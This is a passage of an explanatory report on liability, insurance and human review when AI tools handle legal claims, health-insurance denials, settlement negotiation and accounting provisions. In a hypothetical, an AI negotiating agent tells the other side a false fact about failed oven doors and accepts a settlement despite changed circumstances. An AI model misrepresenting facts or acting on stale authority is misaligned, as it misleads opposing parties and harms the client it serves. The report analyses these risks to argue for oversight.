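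In the United States, whether the lawyer's insurer pays depends on the policy. Insurance Insider US's *Lawyers test case for professional liability AI risks* reported in May 2026 that most professional liability policies still didn't mention AI, but brokers had seen some sweeping exclusions on lawyers' policies. The insurer Hamilton introduced exclusions as early as 2024, and Berkley has one for claims "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" the actual or alleged use of AI. Crawford (2026), in *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies*, warns that overbroad wording could exclude a loss caused by a typo in an email program's suggested reply. Prior approval might not restore cover under an exclusion that broad, because the claim would still arise from the use of AI.

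These exclusions are different from three better-known ones from the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard forms for the industry. Those three apply to general liability policies, which cover losses such as bodily injury and property damage, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

Where a policy doesn't mention AI, human review probably affects coverage. Burke says underwriters expect to cover claims with an AI component if the firm used AI appropriately. But if a firm filed a brief with six fictitious cases and hadn't verified them adequately, Burke thinks an insurer could argue this was no longer a legal service. Crawford expects similar arguments about professionals who rely on AI output without oversight. Courts usually interpret exclusions narrowly, which favours the policyholder, but that may help less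 when the dispute is about what the policy covers. ACEDS adds that some malpractice insurers are introducing exclusions or limits for more autonomous uses. A US firm that plans to let an agent act alone should therefore ask its insurer first.

Clients in England and Wales have much better protection. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's *SRA Indemnity Insurance Rules* require every firm it authorises to have cover of at least £2 million per claim, or £3 million for most incorporated firms. The rules list the only exclusions insurers may use, and AI is not one of them. An insurer also can't refuse to pay because the firm broke a condition of the policy. If the policy required a solicitor to approve every filing and nobody did, the insurer would still have to pay the client. It could then seek reimbursement from a partner who knowingly or recklessly allowed the breach, which gives partners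 a personal reason to comply.

This protection has limits. The rules let an insurer treat similar errors in a series of related matters as one claim. If an agent ruined 1,000 debt claims worth £5,000 each, the loss would be £5 million, but the minimum cover for a single insurance claim is £3 million at most. Whether the debts of unrelated clients count as "related matters" would be open to argument. Firms often buy extra cover above the minimum, but Howden's *October 2025 PII renewal trends* notes that the SRA's minimum terms don't apply to this extra cover, so an insurer could exclude AI from it. According to the Law Gazette, there had been no significant AI-related claims by the second half of 2026, though some insurers now ask firms about their use of AI.

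The firm will probably recover little from the company that sold it the agent. Harvey's *Platform Agreement* (2026) describes the service as "a research tool" whose output is not legal advice and may contain errors. It excludes liability for lost profits and other indirect losses, and for most claims it caps liability at $250,000 or the customer's fees for the past 12 months, whichever is greater. Harvey promises to defend customers against claims that the service infringes intellectual property, but not against claims over bad legal work. Cognition sells agents for non-legal work, and its *Master Services Agreement* leaves the customer to decide where human review is appropriate and disclaims liability for the customer's failure to review output.

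Negligence cases over law firms' use of generative AI do not name the vendors, according to an Insurance Insider US report citing Testudo, which arranges AI liability insurance. The firm takes on the liability by reviewing the output before passing it on. A firm would struggle to avoid liability by skipping the review, since terms like Cognition's also apply to unreviewed output. ACEDS says some firms negotiate for audit rights and shared responsibility, which a large firm is more likely to obtain than a sole practitioner.

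Consumers are in a similar position. OpenAI has revised its terms on using ChatGPT for legal advice. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* calls the change "just a shift in liability". It is unclear whether the terms would work as a defence in court.

### Could liability replace prior approval?

If whoever runs an agent had to pay for all the harm it caused, they would have a financial reason to make it safe, and the law might not need to require prior approval. Amir and colleagues oppose mandatory review, but they think ordinary liability would fail because providers disclaim responsibility in their terms, proving what went wrong inside an AI system is expensive, and people who use AI because they can't afford a lawyer would need one to sue.

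Many providers are also too small to pay for the losses their tools could cause. Suppose a start-up with $1 million in assets gives 10,000 users the same wrong deadline, and each loses $500. The users have lost $5 million but can recover at most $1 million, so the company has no financial reason to worry about the other $4 million.

Amir and colleagues propose liability insurance instead. Users would claim directly from the insurer without going to court, and the insurer would monitor the AI's performance and charge unreliable providers more. In their example, an error gets a $5,000 small claim dismissed. The insurer covers the user's full loss, and the provider bears a $1,000 deductible.

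The price of insurance would depend on the agent's error rate. If the agent ruins 1% of claims worth $5,000 each, the insurer must collect at least $50 per claim to cover its payouts, which is as much as the lawyer's ten-minute check costs. At an error rate of 0.1%, the minimum falls to $5. Insurance could then be much cheaper than review, and it would also cover errors that a reviewer would have missed.

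Liability backed by compulsory insurance has two serious problems. Users who never learn that the advice was wrong won't claim, so the insurer would have to look for errors itself. Money is also a poor remedy for some losses, such as a tenant's home or a parent's time with a child. Some American insurers are currently excluding AI from coverage, although Insurance Journal quotes a lawyer who thinks others may cover it for an extra premium. Insured liability could plausibly replace a lawyer's approval for small money claims, but it is a poor substitute where the loss is not mainly financial. Without insurance, liability wouldn't reliably compensate even Joe.

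### Disagreements about facts and about values

Some of this dispute is about facts that researchers, firms and insurers could establish.

| Disputed question | Evidence that would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| Do agents make more serious errors than a firm's staff when they send or file documents? | Results of similar files handled each way, including errors that surfaced months later |
| Does a lawyer's check save more than it costs? | The share of planted errors that lawyers catch, and the loss each would have caused |
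| Does AI make it cheaper to win a case, or only to argue one? | Both sides' total spending before and after they adopt AI |
| Do junior lawyers lose skill? | Tests of trainees' work without AI, repeated over several years |
| Will insurers cover unsupervised acts? | Renewal terms, and the first court rulings on AI exclusions |

Better data wouldn't settle every disagreement, because people can accept the same figures and still reach different conclusions. For example, a service might file 1,000 small claims that nobody would otherwise have brought, without any lawyer's review. It recovers money for 600 users, while 10 receive a court penalty that they can't afford. On Markovich's test, the service is probably a clear improvement on no help. Amir and colleagues consider it unjust for the provider and most users to benefit while a few bear catastrophic losses, so they would want the 10 compensated.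 Filevine would still leave the most serious decisions, such as a final settlement, to an accountable person, because it doesn't think probabilities can justify them.

People also disagree about who may accept the risk. The supplier can discuss it with a lawyer and decide to let an agent send its payment reminders. Joe can accept it by ticking a box on a website, but he may not understand that a court could penalise him for citing a case the software invented. People who prioritise his freedom to choose would let him tick the box, while those who prioritise protecting him would require the service to carry insurance before offering him the choice.

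## Who should decide when claims are accepted, refused or settled?

The people harmed by an AI tool's mistake with a claim often had no say in whether to use the tool. Suppose the door of one of the supplier's ovens falls off and burns a freelance cook at the hotel. The cook hires a lawyer and claims $60,000 from the supplier for medical bills, lost earnings and pain. The supplier's liability insurer handles the defence. The cook may get too little if the insurer's software undervalues the burns, and might have got nothing if the law firm's intake tool had rejected the case.

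### The claimant's side

| Step | What AI tools do | Possible error | Who bears the cost | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Interview the caller, collect documents | Quotes the wrong fee | The firm or the cook | Usually, before the cook signs |
| Conflict check | Search the firm's records for related names | Misses that the firm already acts for the supplier | Both clients | Rarely, once the cook has revealed confidential facts |
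| Merits screening | Estimate the chance of winning and the likely award | Rejects a good case | The cook | Only until the time limit for suing passes |
| Demand letter | Summarise medical records, add up bills, draft the letter | Leaves out future skin grafts | The cook | Usually, until the parties settle |
| Negotiation | Predict what the insurer will pay, draft counter-offers | Reveals the cook's lowest figure | The cook | No |
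| Settlement | Draft and check the agreement | Gives up a claim the cook meant to keep | The cook | Rarely |

A chatbot should ask for the names first, so that someone can check for conflicts before it takes down the cook's whole story. Otherwise, the firm may be left holding confidential facts about a case against its own client. A tool can search for related companies faster than a clerk, but a lawyer should decide whether a match is a conflict. NWSidebar points out that Oregon's opinion on intake agents does not address whether a fee quoted by the agent could bind the firm by contract.

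Merits screening is the easiest step to neglect, because a rejected enquiry usually leaves no case file for a lawyer to review. Neglecting it can be expensive for the firm. In *Togstad v. Vesely*, a 1980 Minnesota case, a lawyer told a woman that he didn't think she had a malpractice case. She waited a year before asking another lawyer, and by then it was too late to sue. The court upheld an award of nearly $650,000 against the first lawyer's firm, although she had never formally hired it. A chatbot that tells the cook "you have no case" creates a similar risk. A lawyer should therefore approve rejections, or at least read a sample of them while there is still time to sue.

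### The insurer's side

| Step | What AI tools do | Possible error | Who bears the cost | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Sort claims by size and difficulty, flag possible fraud | Flags an honest claim | The claimant, through delay | The flag, but not the delay |
| Valuation | Compare the injury with past claims, suggest a range | Undervalues scarring | The claimant or the policyholder | Until settlement or judgment |
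| Offer | Suggest a figure, draft the letter | Adds a zero | The insurer | Rarely, once the claimant accepts |
| Refusal | Compare the claim with the policy, draft the reasons | Misreads an exclusion | The claimant or the policyholder | On appeal or in court, if the person persists |
| Payment | Approve simple claims, send the money | Pays the same bill twice | Whoever funds the claim | Sometimes, by recovering the money |

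Insurers have used a program called Colossus since the 1990s to turn details of an injury and its treatment into a suggested settlement range. In 2010 the American insurer Allstate agreed to pay $10 million to end an investigation by state regulators, who had found that the company did not adjust the program's values consistently. A claims handler who reviews one file at a time would struggle to notice such a problem, because each figure looks normal compared with the last one. To find it, the insurer would have to compare valuations across many files.

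A low valuation can also hurt the insurer's own customer. Suppose the cook's burns turn out to be worse than expected, and the supplier's policy pays at most $100,000. The cook offers to settle for $90,000, but the tool's valuation is $45,000 and the insurer refuses. If a jury then awards $250,000, the supplier may owe the $150,000 that the policy doesn't cover. Many US states make the insurer pay the excess if it unreasonably rejected a settlement within the policy limit, but the supplier might have to sue the insurer to get it.

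### Why refusals get more protection than payments

Insurers and legislatures are generally more willing to let software approve a claim than refuse one. Lemonade, an American insurer that pays some claims within seconds without human involvement, said in 2021 that it never lets AI reject a claim.

The Colorado General Assembly found that coverage decisions, "particularly denials of care", need qualified clinicians who are accountable for them. A patient refused a skin graft may go without it, and money paid a year later won't undo the scarring. Supporters of California's law gave a weaker reason for having humans decide refusals, arguing in statements published by the Office of Senator Becker, the law's sponsor, that software doesn't understand the patient. But an algorithm that misunderstands a patient can also approve the wrong treatment, so this doesn't explain why the rules for refusals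 and approvals should differ.

Insurers also have more reason to look for wrong payments than for wrong refusals, because a wrong refusal saves them money unless the patient appeals, and a sick person may not have the energy to appeal.

That incentive is weaker when the insurer is spending someone else's money. Many large American employers fund their workers' health claims themselves and pay an insurer to administer them. Six such employers sued UnitedHealth in October over allegedly improper claim approvals and undisclosed fees (Emerson, 2026, *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth*). An employer in this position has good reason to want checks on payments too.

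A payment can also work like a refusal. The supplier's insurer might automatically email the cook an offer of $5,000 within an hour, on condition that the cook gives up the rest of the claim. The cook may then accept before learning that the burns need surgery. A rule that applied only to refusals would not cover this, so a person should also have to approve low offers that end a serious claim.

### The statutes on health insurance refusals

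California's SB 1120 took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*. It applies to health plans, insurers that cover medical expenses, and companies that review treatment requests for them, whether they do so before, during or after treatment. Under the law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), an AI system, algorithm or other software tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do that, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

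Other staff may approve requests, and software is probably allowed to approve them alone. One sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" to a clinician, but it refers back to the rule on refusals, so it is better read as covering only refusals.

SB 1120 also regulates the tool. The tool may not rely solely on data about groups of patients, it must be open to inspection, and the plan must periodically review its performance. Plans normally have five business days to decide on a request for future or ongoing treatment, and at most 72 hours if the patient faces a serious and imminent threat. When a plan refuses in writing, it must give the treating provider the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. That makes it harder for a clinician to approve refusals without reading them, since the provider may call to ask for the reasons.

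The law covers only decisions about medical necessity, so the clinician requirement wouldn't apply if the cook's health insurer refused physiotherapy because the policy covers 20 sessions a year. It applies to plans in Medi-Cal, California's programme for people on low incomes, only if the state obtains any necessary federal approval and doesn't put federal funding at risk. It doesn't cover the supplier's liability insurer.

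Four more states passed laws on AI in health insurance decisions in 2025, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). The final version of Arizona's law applies whether or not the insurer used AI. According to the American Medical Association, it requires the insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and exercise independent judgment, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. The table lists eight laws from 2026 and draws mainly on Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026). "Downcoding" means paying a bill as if the provider had performed a cheaper service, which is in effect a partial refusal.

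| State | Rule | Effective date |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, SB 5395 | Only a licensed clinician may deny care as medically unnecessary, and not by relying solely on AI | 11 June 2026 |
| Iowa, HF 2635 | AI may do the first review but can't be the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading a request | 1 July 2026 |
| Indiana, HB 1271 | AI can't be the sole basis for downcoding unless a professional reviews the patient's record | 1 July 2026 |
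| Alabama, SB 63 | AI alone can't decide coverage | 1 October 2026 |
| Colorado, HB 1139 | A qualified professional must review a medical-necessity denial | 1 January 2027 |
| Georgia, SB 444 | A clinical peer must take part in the review before a denial | 1 January 2027 |
| Utah, SB 319 | The reviewer must exercise independent medical judgment | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 3114 | A person must make or review every downcoding decision | 1 January 2028 |

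Holland & Knight (2026) describe the Indiana law, and its effective date comes from RISE's *AI health insurance laws*.

A ban on using AI as the "sole basis" for a refusal is weaker than a rule that a clinician must decide. If a nurse spends two seconds on each recommendation, the insurer could still argue that AI wasn't the sole basis. Iowa limits this problem by also requiring a qualified reviewer or clinical peer to make the denial, according to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). Washington requires insurers to report the percentage of denials that AI aided. That percentage will show how widely insurers use the tools, but not how often clinicians disagreed with them.

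Many patients fall outside these laws because federal law generally exempts employers' self-funded plans from state insurance statutes. InsuranceNewsNet's *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance* describes President Trump's executive order seeking to pre-empt most state regulation of AI. The order can't repeal a state statute by itself, so insurers still have to comply unless Congress or a court decides otherwise.

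### The nH Predict lawsuit

The most closely watched case about AI and refusals concerns Medicare Advantage, under which private insurers provide Medicare benefits. Members of UnitedHealth's plans, or their estates, sued the company in November 2023 after it refused to keep paying for care following a hospital stay. They allege that it used a program called nH Predict, in place of doctors, to make these decisions. The program estimates how much care a patient will need by comparing them with similar patients.

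The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) summarises the plaintiffs' allegation that employees had to follow the program's criteria or risk dismissal. The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth knew the program was inaccurate because more than 90% of claim denials were reversed on appeal. No court has found this to be true, and even if the 90% figure is accurate, it is not the program's error rate. If 10 of 1,000 refused patients appealed and nine won, the reversal rate would be 90%, but nobody would know how many of the other 990 refusals were wrong.

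UnitedHealth Group denies that the nH Predict program refuses anyone care. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that care coordinators at its subsidiary naviHealth, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not deny it. It says they refer doubtful cases to physicians, who alone refuse care and do so without relying on nH Predict. At the time, naviHealth had about 2,000 coordinators and 122 of these physicians.

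However, the company says the coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still needs care. If the program predicts a 14-day stay, a coordinator may schedule the review for day 14, and that review can lead to a refusal. The program may therefore influence which cases reach a physician, and when, even if the physician makes every refusal independently.

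Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims in February 2025 because the federal Medicare Act displaces state law on how Medicare Advantage plans make coverage decisions. On that reasoning, SB 1120 probably wouldn't protect members of these plans either, although federal rules separately require a physician or other appropriate professional to review medical-necessity refusals. The judge let two contract-based claims continue, over whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians make decisions. This question is narrow, because an insurer whose documents said that software decides might not have broken the contract.

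In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether its developers designed it to replace physicians' decisions, but not its source code. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate report that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing is suspicious, but UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's staff and procedures along with the program, so the increase can't be attributed to the program alone.

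In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, UnitedHealth Group maintains its denials and notes that the court has not certified a class. Certification would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of other members. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to request certification and required the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Both dates may have moved, since the court extended an earlier deadline in September and asked the parties to propose further changes.

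### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by legislation, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

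A December 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for insurers to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each letter. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant the loan. Otherwise, the court reasoned, applicants would lose their protection, because the lender usually can't explain how the agency calculated the score.

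The same reasoning could apply to injury claims. Suppose a French insurer buys valuations from an outside company, and its claims handlers almost always offer claimants the suggested figure. The valuation might then count as the decision, even though a handler approved every offer. The court set no percentage above which reliance becomes too strong. Nor does frequent agreement with the valuation prove that handlers rely on it, since the judge in the Wisconsin bail trial usually agreed with the algorithm even without seeing its recommendation. Checking what handlers do when the valuation is plainly wrong would reveal more.

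Article 22 doesn't distinguish between refusals and payments, but it protects only individuals, so the cook could rely on it in Europe but a company that owns a hotel could not. It is stricter about health data, which a fully automated decision may use only with the person's explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 so that an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it instead.

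The United Kingdom loosened its version of the rule with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Most significant decisions can now be fully automated, provided the organisation informs the person, lets them make representations, and provides human intervention if they want to contest the decision. A decision counts as fully automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", so refusals probably still count if a handler only clicks through a list of them. The stricter rule for health data remains. A British insurer could let software refuse a claim for a lost suitcase, but generally couldn't let it refuse an injury claim on the basis of medical records.

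In California, a clinician has to decide before a claim is refused, while the British safeguards mostly depend on the claimant objecting afterwards. Relying on objections is reasonable for a claim about a suitcase, but it would be a poor system for urgent treatment, and it does little for people who don't realise they can object.

### An agent with a limit of $25,000

Suppose now that the supplier has no insurance and must decide for itself whether to pay the cook. It authorises its lawyer to offer up to $25,000, and the lawyer lets an AI agent negotiate by email within that limit. The agent first offers $12,000. After several rounds, the cook's lawyer proposes $24,000 and the agent accepts.

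The comments to Model Rule 1.2(a) allow this kind of advance authority. The supplier has decided it would rather pay $25,000 than fight, and $24,000 is below that amount. A human lawyer with the same instruction could have accepted without calling the client. Insurers also routinely let junior claims handlers settle claims up to a set amount. On this view, asking the supplier to approve each offer would only make it repeat its decision.

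One objection is that the supplier may have trusted its lawyer, but not software, to decide when to go up to $25,000. Under ordinary agency law, a person entrusted with discretion generally can't pass it on without consent. The lawyer should therefore tell the supplier that an AI agent will negotiate. The dollar limit also doesn't control the other terms of the settlement. If the agreement protects the supplier but not the hotel, the cook could still sue the hotel, which might then claim the money from the supplier.

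A harder problem is that a lawyer may rely on advance authority only while circumstances remain materially the same. Suppose the supplier thought it had a 40% chance of losing at trial, with a likely award of $50,000 and $8,000 in legal costs either way. The expected cost of fighting was

0.40 × $50,000 + $8,000 = $28,000

so a limit of $25,000 made sense. During the negotiation, an engineer reports that the cook had removed the door's safety catch. If the chance of losing falls to 15%, the expected cost of fighting becomes

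0.15 × $50,000 + $8,000 = $15,500

The agent stays within its limit when it accepts $24,000, but doing so costs the supplier $8,500 on average. It may not have known about the report, or it may have treated the limit as permission to spend the money. A lawyer who read the report would have asked the supplier for new instructions.

The lawyer has duties too. Model Rule 4.1 forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to the other side. Its comments treat statements about what a client would accept as ordinary bargaining, so the agent could write that the supplier doesn't want to pay more than $15,000. But if the agent wrote that no other oven door had failed when two had, that would be a false statement of material fact. The lawyer might not have known about the statement, but would have to explain why nobody read it, and the cook might be able to get the settlement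 set aside.

No Model Rule expressly requires a lawyer to approve each offer, but Opinion 512 and Alabama's opinion advise against leaving negotiation to AI, and the Florida draft that Robert describes would rule it out. A lawyer who wants to approve only the final deal may also be too late, because if the agent offers $20,000 and the cook accepts, there is usually nothing left to approve. A counter-offer can be risky too, because it normally ends the other side's offer. If the cook offers to settle for $24,000 and the agent replies with $22,000, the cook no longer has to accept $24,000.

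The lawyer should therefore approve each offer before the agent sends it. At $300 an hour, spending five minutes on each of six offers costs $150. The review is worth that cost if it has more than about a 1.8% chance of preventing an $8,500 mistake.

Advance authority probably satisfies the supplier's right to decide the amount if the supplier knew about the agent and agreed to the other terms. The lawyer still has a duty to supervise the negotiation. The case for approving each offer is much weaker if the supplier faces 200 late-delivery complaints worth $100 each. The supplier and its lawyer could set the wording and the maximum payment once, let the agent make the offers and review a sample of them, although that would still go against Alabama's advice.

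## Who should approve litigation provisions and contract clauses?

While the supplier's lawyer negotiates with the burned cook, the supplier's finance officer has to decide how to record the claim in the accounts. If the supplier will probably have to pay, it may need to record a litigation provision before anyone settles. A provision lowers the profit the supplier reports to its owners and bank, though it doesn't set any money aside. An AI tool can read the case file and suggest a probability of losing and an amount to record. The finance officer can revise a wrong figure next year, but by then the bank may have renewed a loan because of it.

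### When a company has to record a loss

Listed companies in the EU and many other places follow the standards of the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), whose rules on provisions are in *International Accounting Standard 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets* (IAS 37). A company must record a provision if it has an obligation from a past event, will probably have to pay, and can estimate the amount reliably. "Probably" here means more likely than not. The parties to a lawsuit often disagree about whether any obligation exists, so the company has to weigh all the evidence, including expert opinion. If there is probably no obligation, the company records no provision but describes the claim in the notes to its accounts as a **contingent liability**, unless the chance of paying is remote.

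American companies follow ASC 450-20, a similar rule from the Financial Accounting Standards Board. They record a loss if it is probable and they can reasonably estimate it. The rule defines "probable" as "likely to occur" and gives no percentage. In its guide *Loss Contingencies and Commitments*, the accounting firm Deloitte puts the threshold at 70% or more, though it acknowledges that practice varies. Companies usually treat a chance of 10% or less as remote, and they disclose claims that fall between the two thresholds.

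The IASB is amending IAS 37, but mostly in ways that matter little for lawsuits. *Plan for completing redeliberations* (IASB, 2026) says the proposals cover when an obligation exists, which costs to count, and what interest rate to use when discounting payments years away, but don't include a new probability threshold. The board has also narrowed the proposal on costs so that it won't affect legal fees in a dispute over money (IFRS Foundation, *Project update*, 2026). The amendments weren't final when the board last discussed them, on 18 November (IASB, 2026). The American rule has not changed significantly for decades, according to Deloitte's *Contingencies, Loss Recoveries, and Guarantees* (2025).

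The two rules can give very different results for the same claims.

| Claims against the company | IAS 37 | ASC 450-20 |
|---|---|---|
| One claim for €10 million, 48% likely to succeed | Disclose | Disclose |
| The same claim, 52% likely to succeed | Record a sum near €10 million | Disclose |
| 1,000 similar claims for €5,000, each 20% likely to succeed | Record €1 million | Probably the same, if past experience supports the estimate |
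| A probable loss of €2 million to €6 million, with no figure more likely than another | Record €4 million | Record €2 million |

### One large claim near the threshold

Suppose an AI tool reviews a new witness statement and raises the chance of losing the €10 million claim from 48% to 52%. The company's expected loss rises by only €400,000, from €4.8 million to €5.2 million, but under IAS 37 the recorded liability could jump from nothing to almost €10 million. Under the American rule the recorded liability would not change, because both figures are well below 70%. An American company would face the same problem if the estimate moved from 68% to 72%.

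No tool is likely to be accurate enough to distinguish a 48% chance of losing from a 52% chance. A tool that reported how often companies had lost similar cases would need about 2,400 of them for a margin of error of two percentage points either way, at the usual 95% confidence level. Few kinds of €10 million dispute have that many close precedents. A language model may also give a different percentage when someone asks the same question again, so a finance officer who wants to report a good year could keep asking until the answer is 48%.

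A person should therefore decide whether the claim meets the threshold for a provision, and write down the reasons. The witness statement might matter because it shows that the company knew about a defect, and a lawyer can explain that reason and an auditor can check it. The tool's percentage is more useful for deciding which claims to escalate. For example, a company using IAS 37 could require a lawyer and the finance officer to discuss any large claim that the tool rates between 35% and 65%. They should also review the largest claims whatever the percentage, since a mistaken 15% would otherwise keep a claim out of the discussion.

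The amount needs a decision too. IAS 37 says that the most likely outcome, here €10 million, may be the best estimate for a single obligation, but that the company should also consider other possible outcomes, and paying nothing is almost as likely. It also describes the best estimate as what the company would rationally pay to settle, and a company that considered only the average outcome would pay about €5.2 million. Accountants usually start from the most likely outcome for a single claim, so a figure near €10 million is easier to defend. If a tool multiplies the claim by the probability and reports €5.2 million, its figure rests on the average outcome, and the reviewer may not know that.

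### A thousand small claims

If the company looked at each €5,000 claim separately, it would record nothing, because it will probably win each one. IAS 37 instead tells it to consider similar obligations as a group. The company will almost certainly lose some of them, so it records the expected value:

1,000 × €5,000 × 20% = €1,000,000

If the model is biased and the true chance of losing is 23%, the expected loss is €1,150,000 and the provision is €150,000 too low. A lawyer who checked the claims one by one would be unlikely to notice, because hardly anyone can tell a 20% chance of losing from a 23% chance by reading a case.

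The company would learn more by comparing the model's past forecasts with what happened. If the model gave 1,000 closed claims a 20% chance of loss each, the company should have lost about 200 of them. If it lost 230, the forecasts were probably too low, because accurate forecasts would be followed by that many losses or more only about 1% of the time, assuming the claims were independent. The test needs many claims, because with only 100, the company would expect 20 losses, and chance alone would produce 23 or more about a quarter of the time.

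Approval should focus on the model's assumptions: the loss rate, the average payment, and which claims belong in the group. A finance officer and a lawyer could approve these every quarter and let the software calculate the total. They should also approve any change of model.

The grouping deserves the most attention. If 20 of the claimants allege burns and the others complain about late delivery, the company shouldn't use the average payment to estimate the burns claims. The calculation also changes if all 1,000 claims depend on the same legal question, such as whether a standard clause is valid, because the company would then lose nearly all of them or nearly none. That is closer to a single €5 million dispute with a 20% chance of loss, which IAS 37 would normally require the company to disclose without recording a provision. A model that looks at each file separately may correctly estimate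 a 20% chance of loss for every claim and still lead the company to record a €1 million provision that it shouldn't.

### A range with no best estimate

In the last row of the table, both rules require the company to record an amount because a loss is probable. IAS 37 uses the midpoint when every figure in the range is equally likely, which gives €4 million. The American rule uses the minimum, €2 million, and the company discloses that it could lose up to €4 million more.

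Under the American rule, a company records the minimum only if no figure in the range is a better estimate than the others. AI tools usually produce a single figure when asked for one, whether or not the evidence supports it. If the tool suggests €5 million and the company accepts this as a better estimate, the recorded loss rises from €2 million to €5 million. A person should decide whether evidence, such as three recent judgments for similar injuries, supports the figure. The bottom of the range also matters more under the American rule. If the tool raises it from €2 million to €3 million, an American company records €1 million more, whereas the midpoint used under IAS 37 rises by only €500,000.

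An AI agent can also change the accounts by making a settlement offer. Under American rules, an offer "is generally presumed to establish a minimum" probable loss, according to PwC's *US GAAP*, although specific facts can overcome the presumption. If an agent offers €3 million to settle a claim for which the company has recorded nothing, the company may have to record at least €3 million. Deloitte lists failing to do this as a common pitfall. An offer sent in January can affect the December accounts if the company hasn't issued them yet. Whoever approves large offers should tell the finance team before the agent sends them.

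Another likely error is subtracting an expected insurance payment from the provision. If the cook claims $60,000 and the supplier is insured, a tool might calculate the supplier's loss as zero. Under IAS 37, the supplier must normally record the whole provision if it would have to pay when its insurer didn't. It may record the insurer's payment as a separate asset only when that payment is virtually certain.

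### Who signs, and what an auditor may ask

IAS 37 leaves the estimates to "the judgement of the management of the entity", helped by experience of similar cases and sometimes by independent experts. The company's lawyers advise on the chance of losing and the likely award. The finance officer uses that advice to decide whether the claim meets the accounting test and what sum to record. For large claims, the audit committee, a group of directors who oversee the accounts, should also review the decision. The outside auditor tests the result but shouldn't make the estimate, because it would then be auditing its own work.

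A lawyer's approval alone isn't enough because lawyers and accountants use the same words differently. A lawyer who writes that the company will "more likely than not" lose has described a loss that meets the threshold for a provision under IAS 37, but not necessarily under the American rule. Deloitte warns that even if a lawyer plans to defend a case vigorously, the company must still assess its probable loss. An AI tool that turns lawyers' letters into percentages could easily misread either phrase, so when the answer affects the accounts, the finance officer should ask the lawyer what they meant.

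Deloitte advises managers to review the reasons behind a lawyer's opinion and check them against the evidence. Software estimates should get at least the same scrutiny. An auditor could reasonably ask which version of the tool produced the estimate, which documents it read, how accurate its earlier estimates were, and whether anyone ran it more than once. A company that can cite only the tool's 48% estimate will have trouble defending its decision not to record €10 million. American regulators already ask such questions about older methods. According to Deloitte, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission have frequently asked companies with asbestos claims for more detail on how they decided that they could estimate losses for, say, 20 years but no further.

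### Could an opponent get hold of the estimate?

A company's estimate that it will probably lose €10 million would be very useful to the person suing it. Published accounts usually reveal less, because IAS 37 lets a company combine similar provisions. But the company must show how much it added to those provisions during the year, so one very large claim may be easy to spot. In extremely rare cases, where disclosure would seriously prejudice the company's position in the dispute, the standard lets it withhold the details. The company must still record the provision, describe the general nature of the dispute and explain why it withheld the details.

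The other side could also ask a court for the tool's output. In the United States, a company can often protect documents prepared because of litigation, but estimates for the accounts are less secure. In *United States v. Textron* (2009), a federal appeals court let the tax authority obtain a company's estimates of its chances in tax disputes, reasoning that the company had prepared them for its accounts and not for use in litigation. A different appeals court held in *United States v. Deloitte* (2010) that a company doesn't lose this protection merely by showing its lawyers' analysis to its auditor. Protection may therefore depend on who ran the tool and why. A lawyer who uses it to plan the defence has a better argument than a finance assistant who uses it to prepare the accounts.

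Records that satisfy an auditor could also help the company's opponent in a lawsuit. For example, a log showing that the company ran the tool four times and used the lowest answer would be embarrassing in court. A company generally has to preserve relevant evidence once it expects a lawsuit, so deleting the log isn't a solution. It would be safer to have a lawyer direct the analysis, limit who can see it, and give the finance team only what it needs to justify the figure.

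### How accurate are AI estimates of litigation losses?

There is little public evidence about companies that use AI to set litigation provisions. The surveys of lawyers' AI use described earlier don't count such companies, and the legal benchmarks don't test this task. A good score on legal questions doesn't show that a model's 20% forecasts come true 20% of the time.

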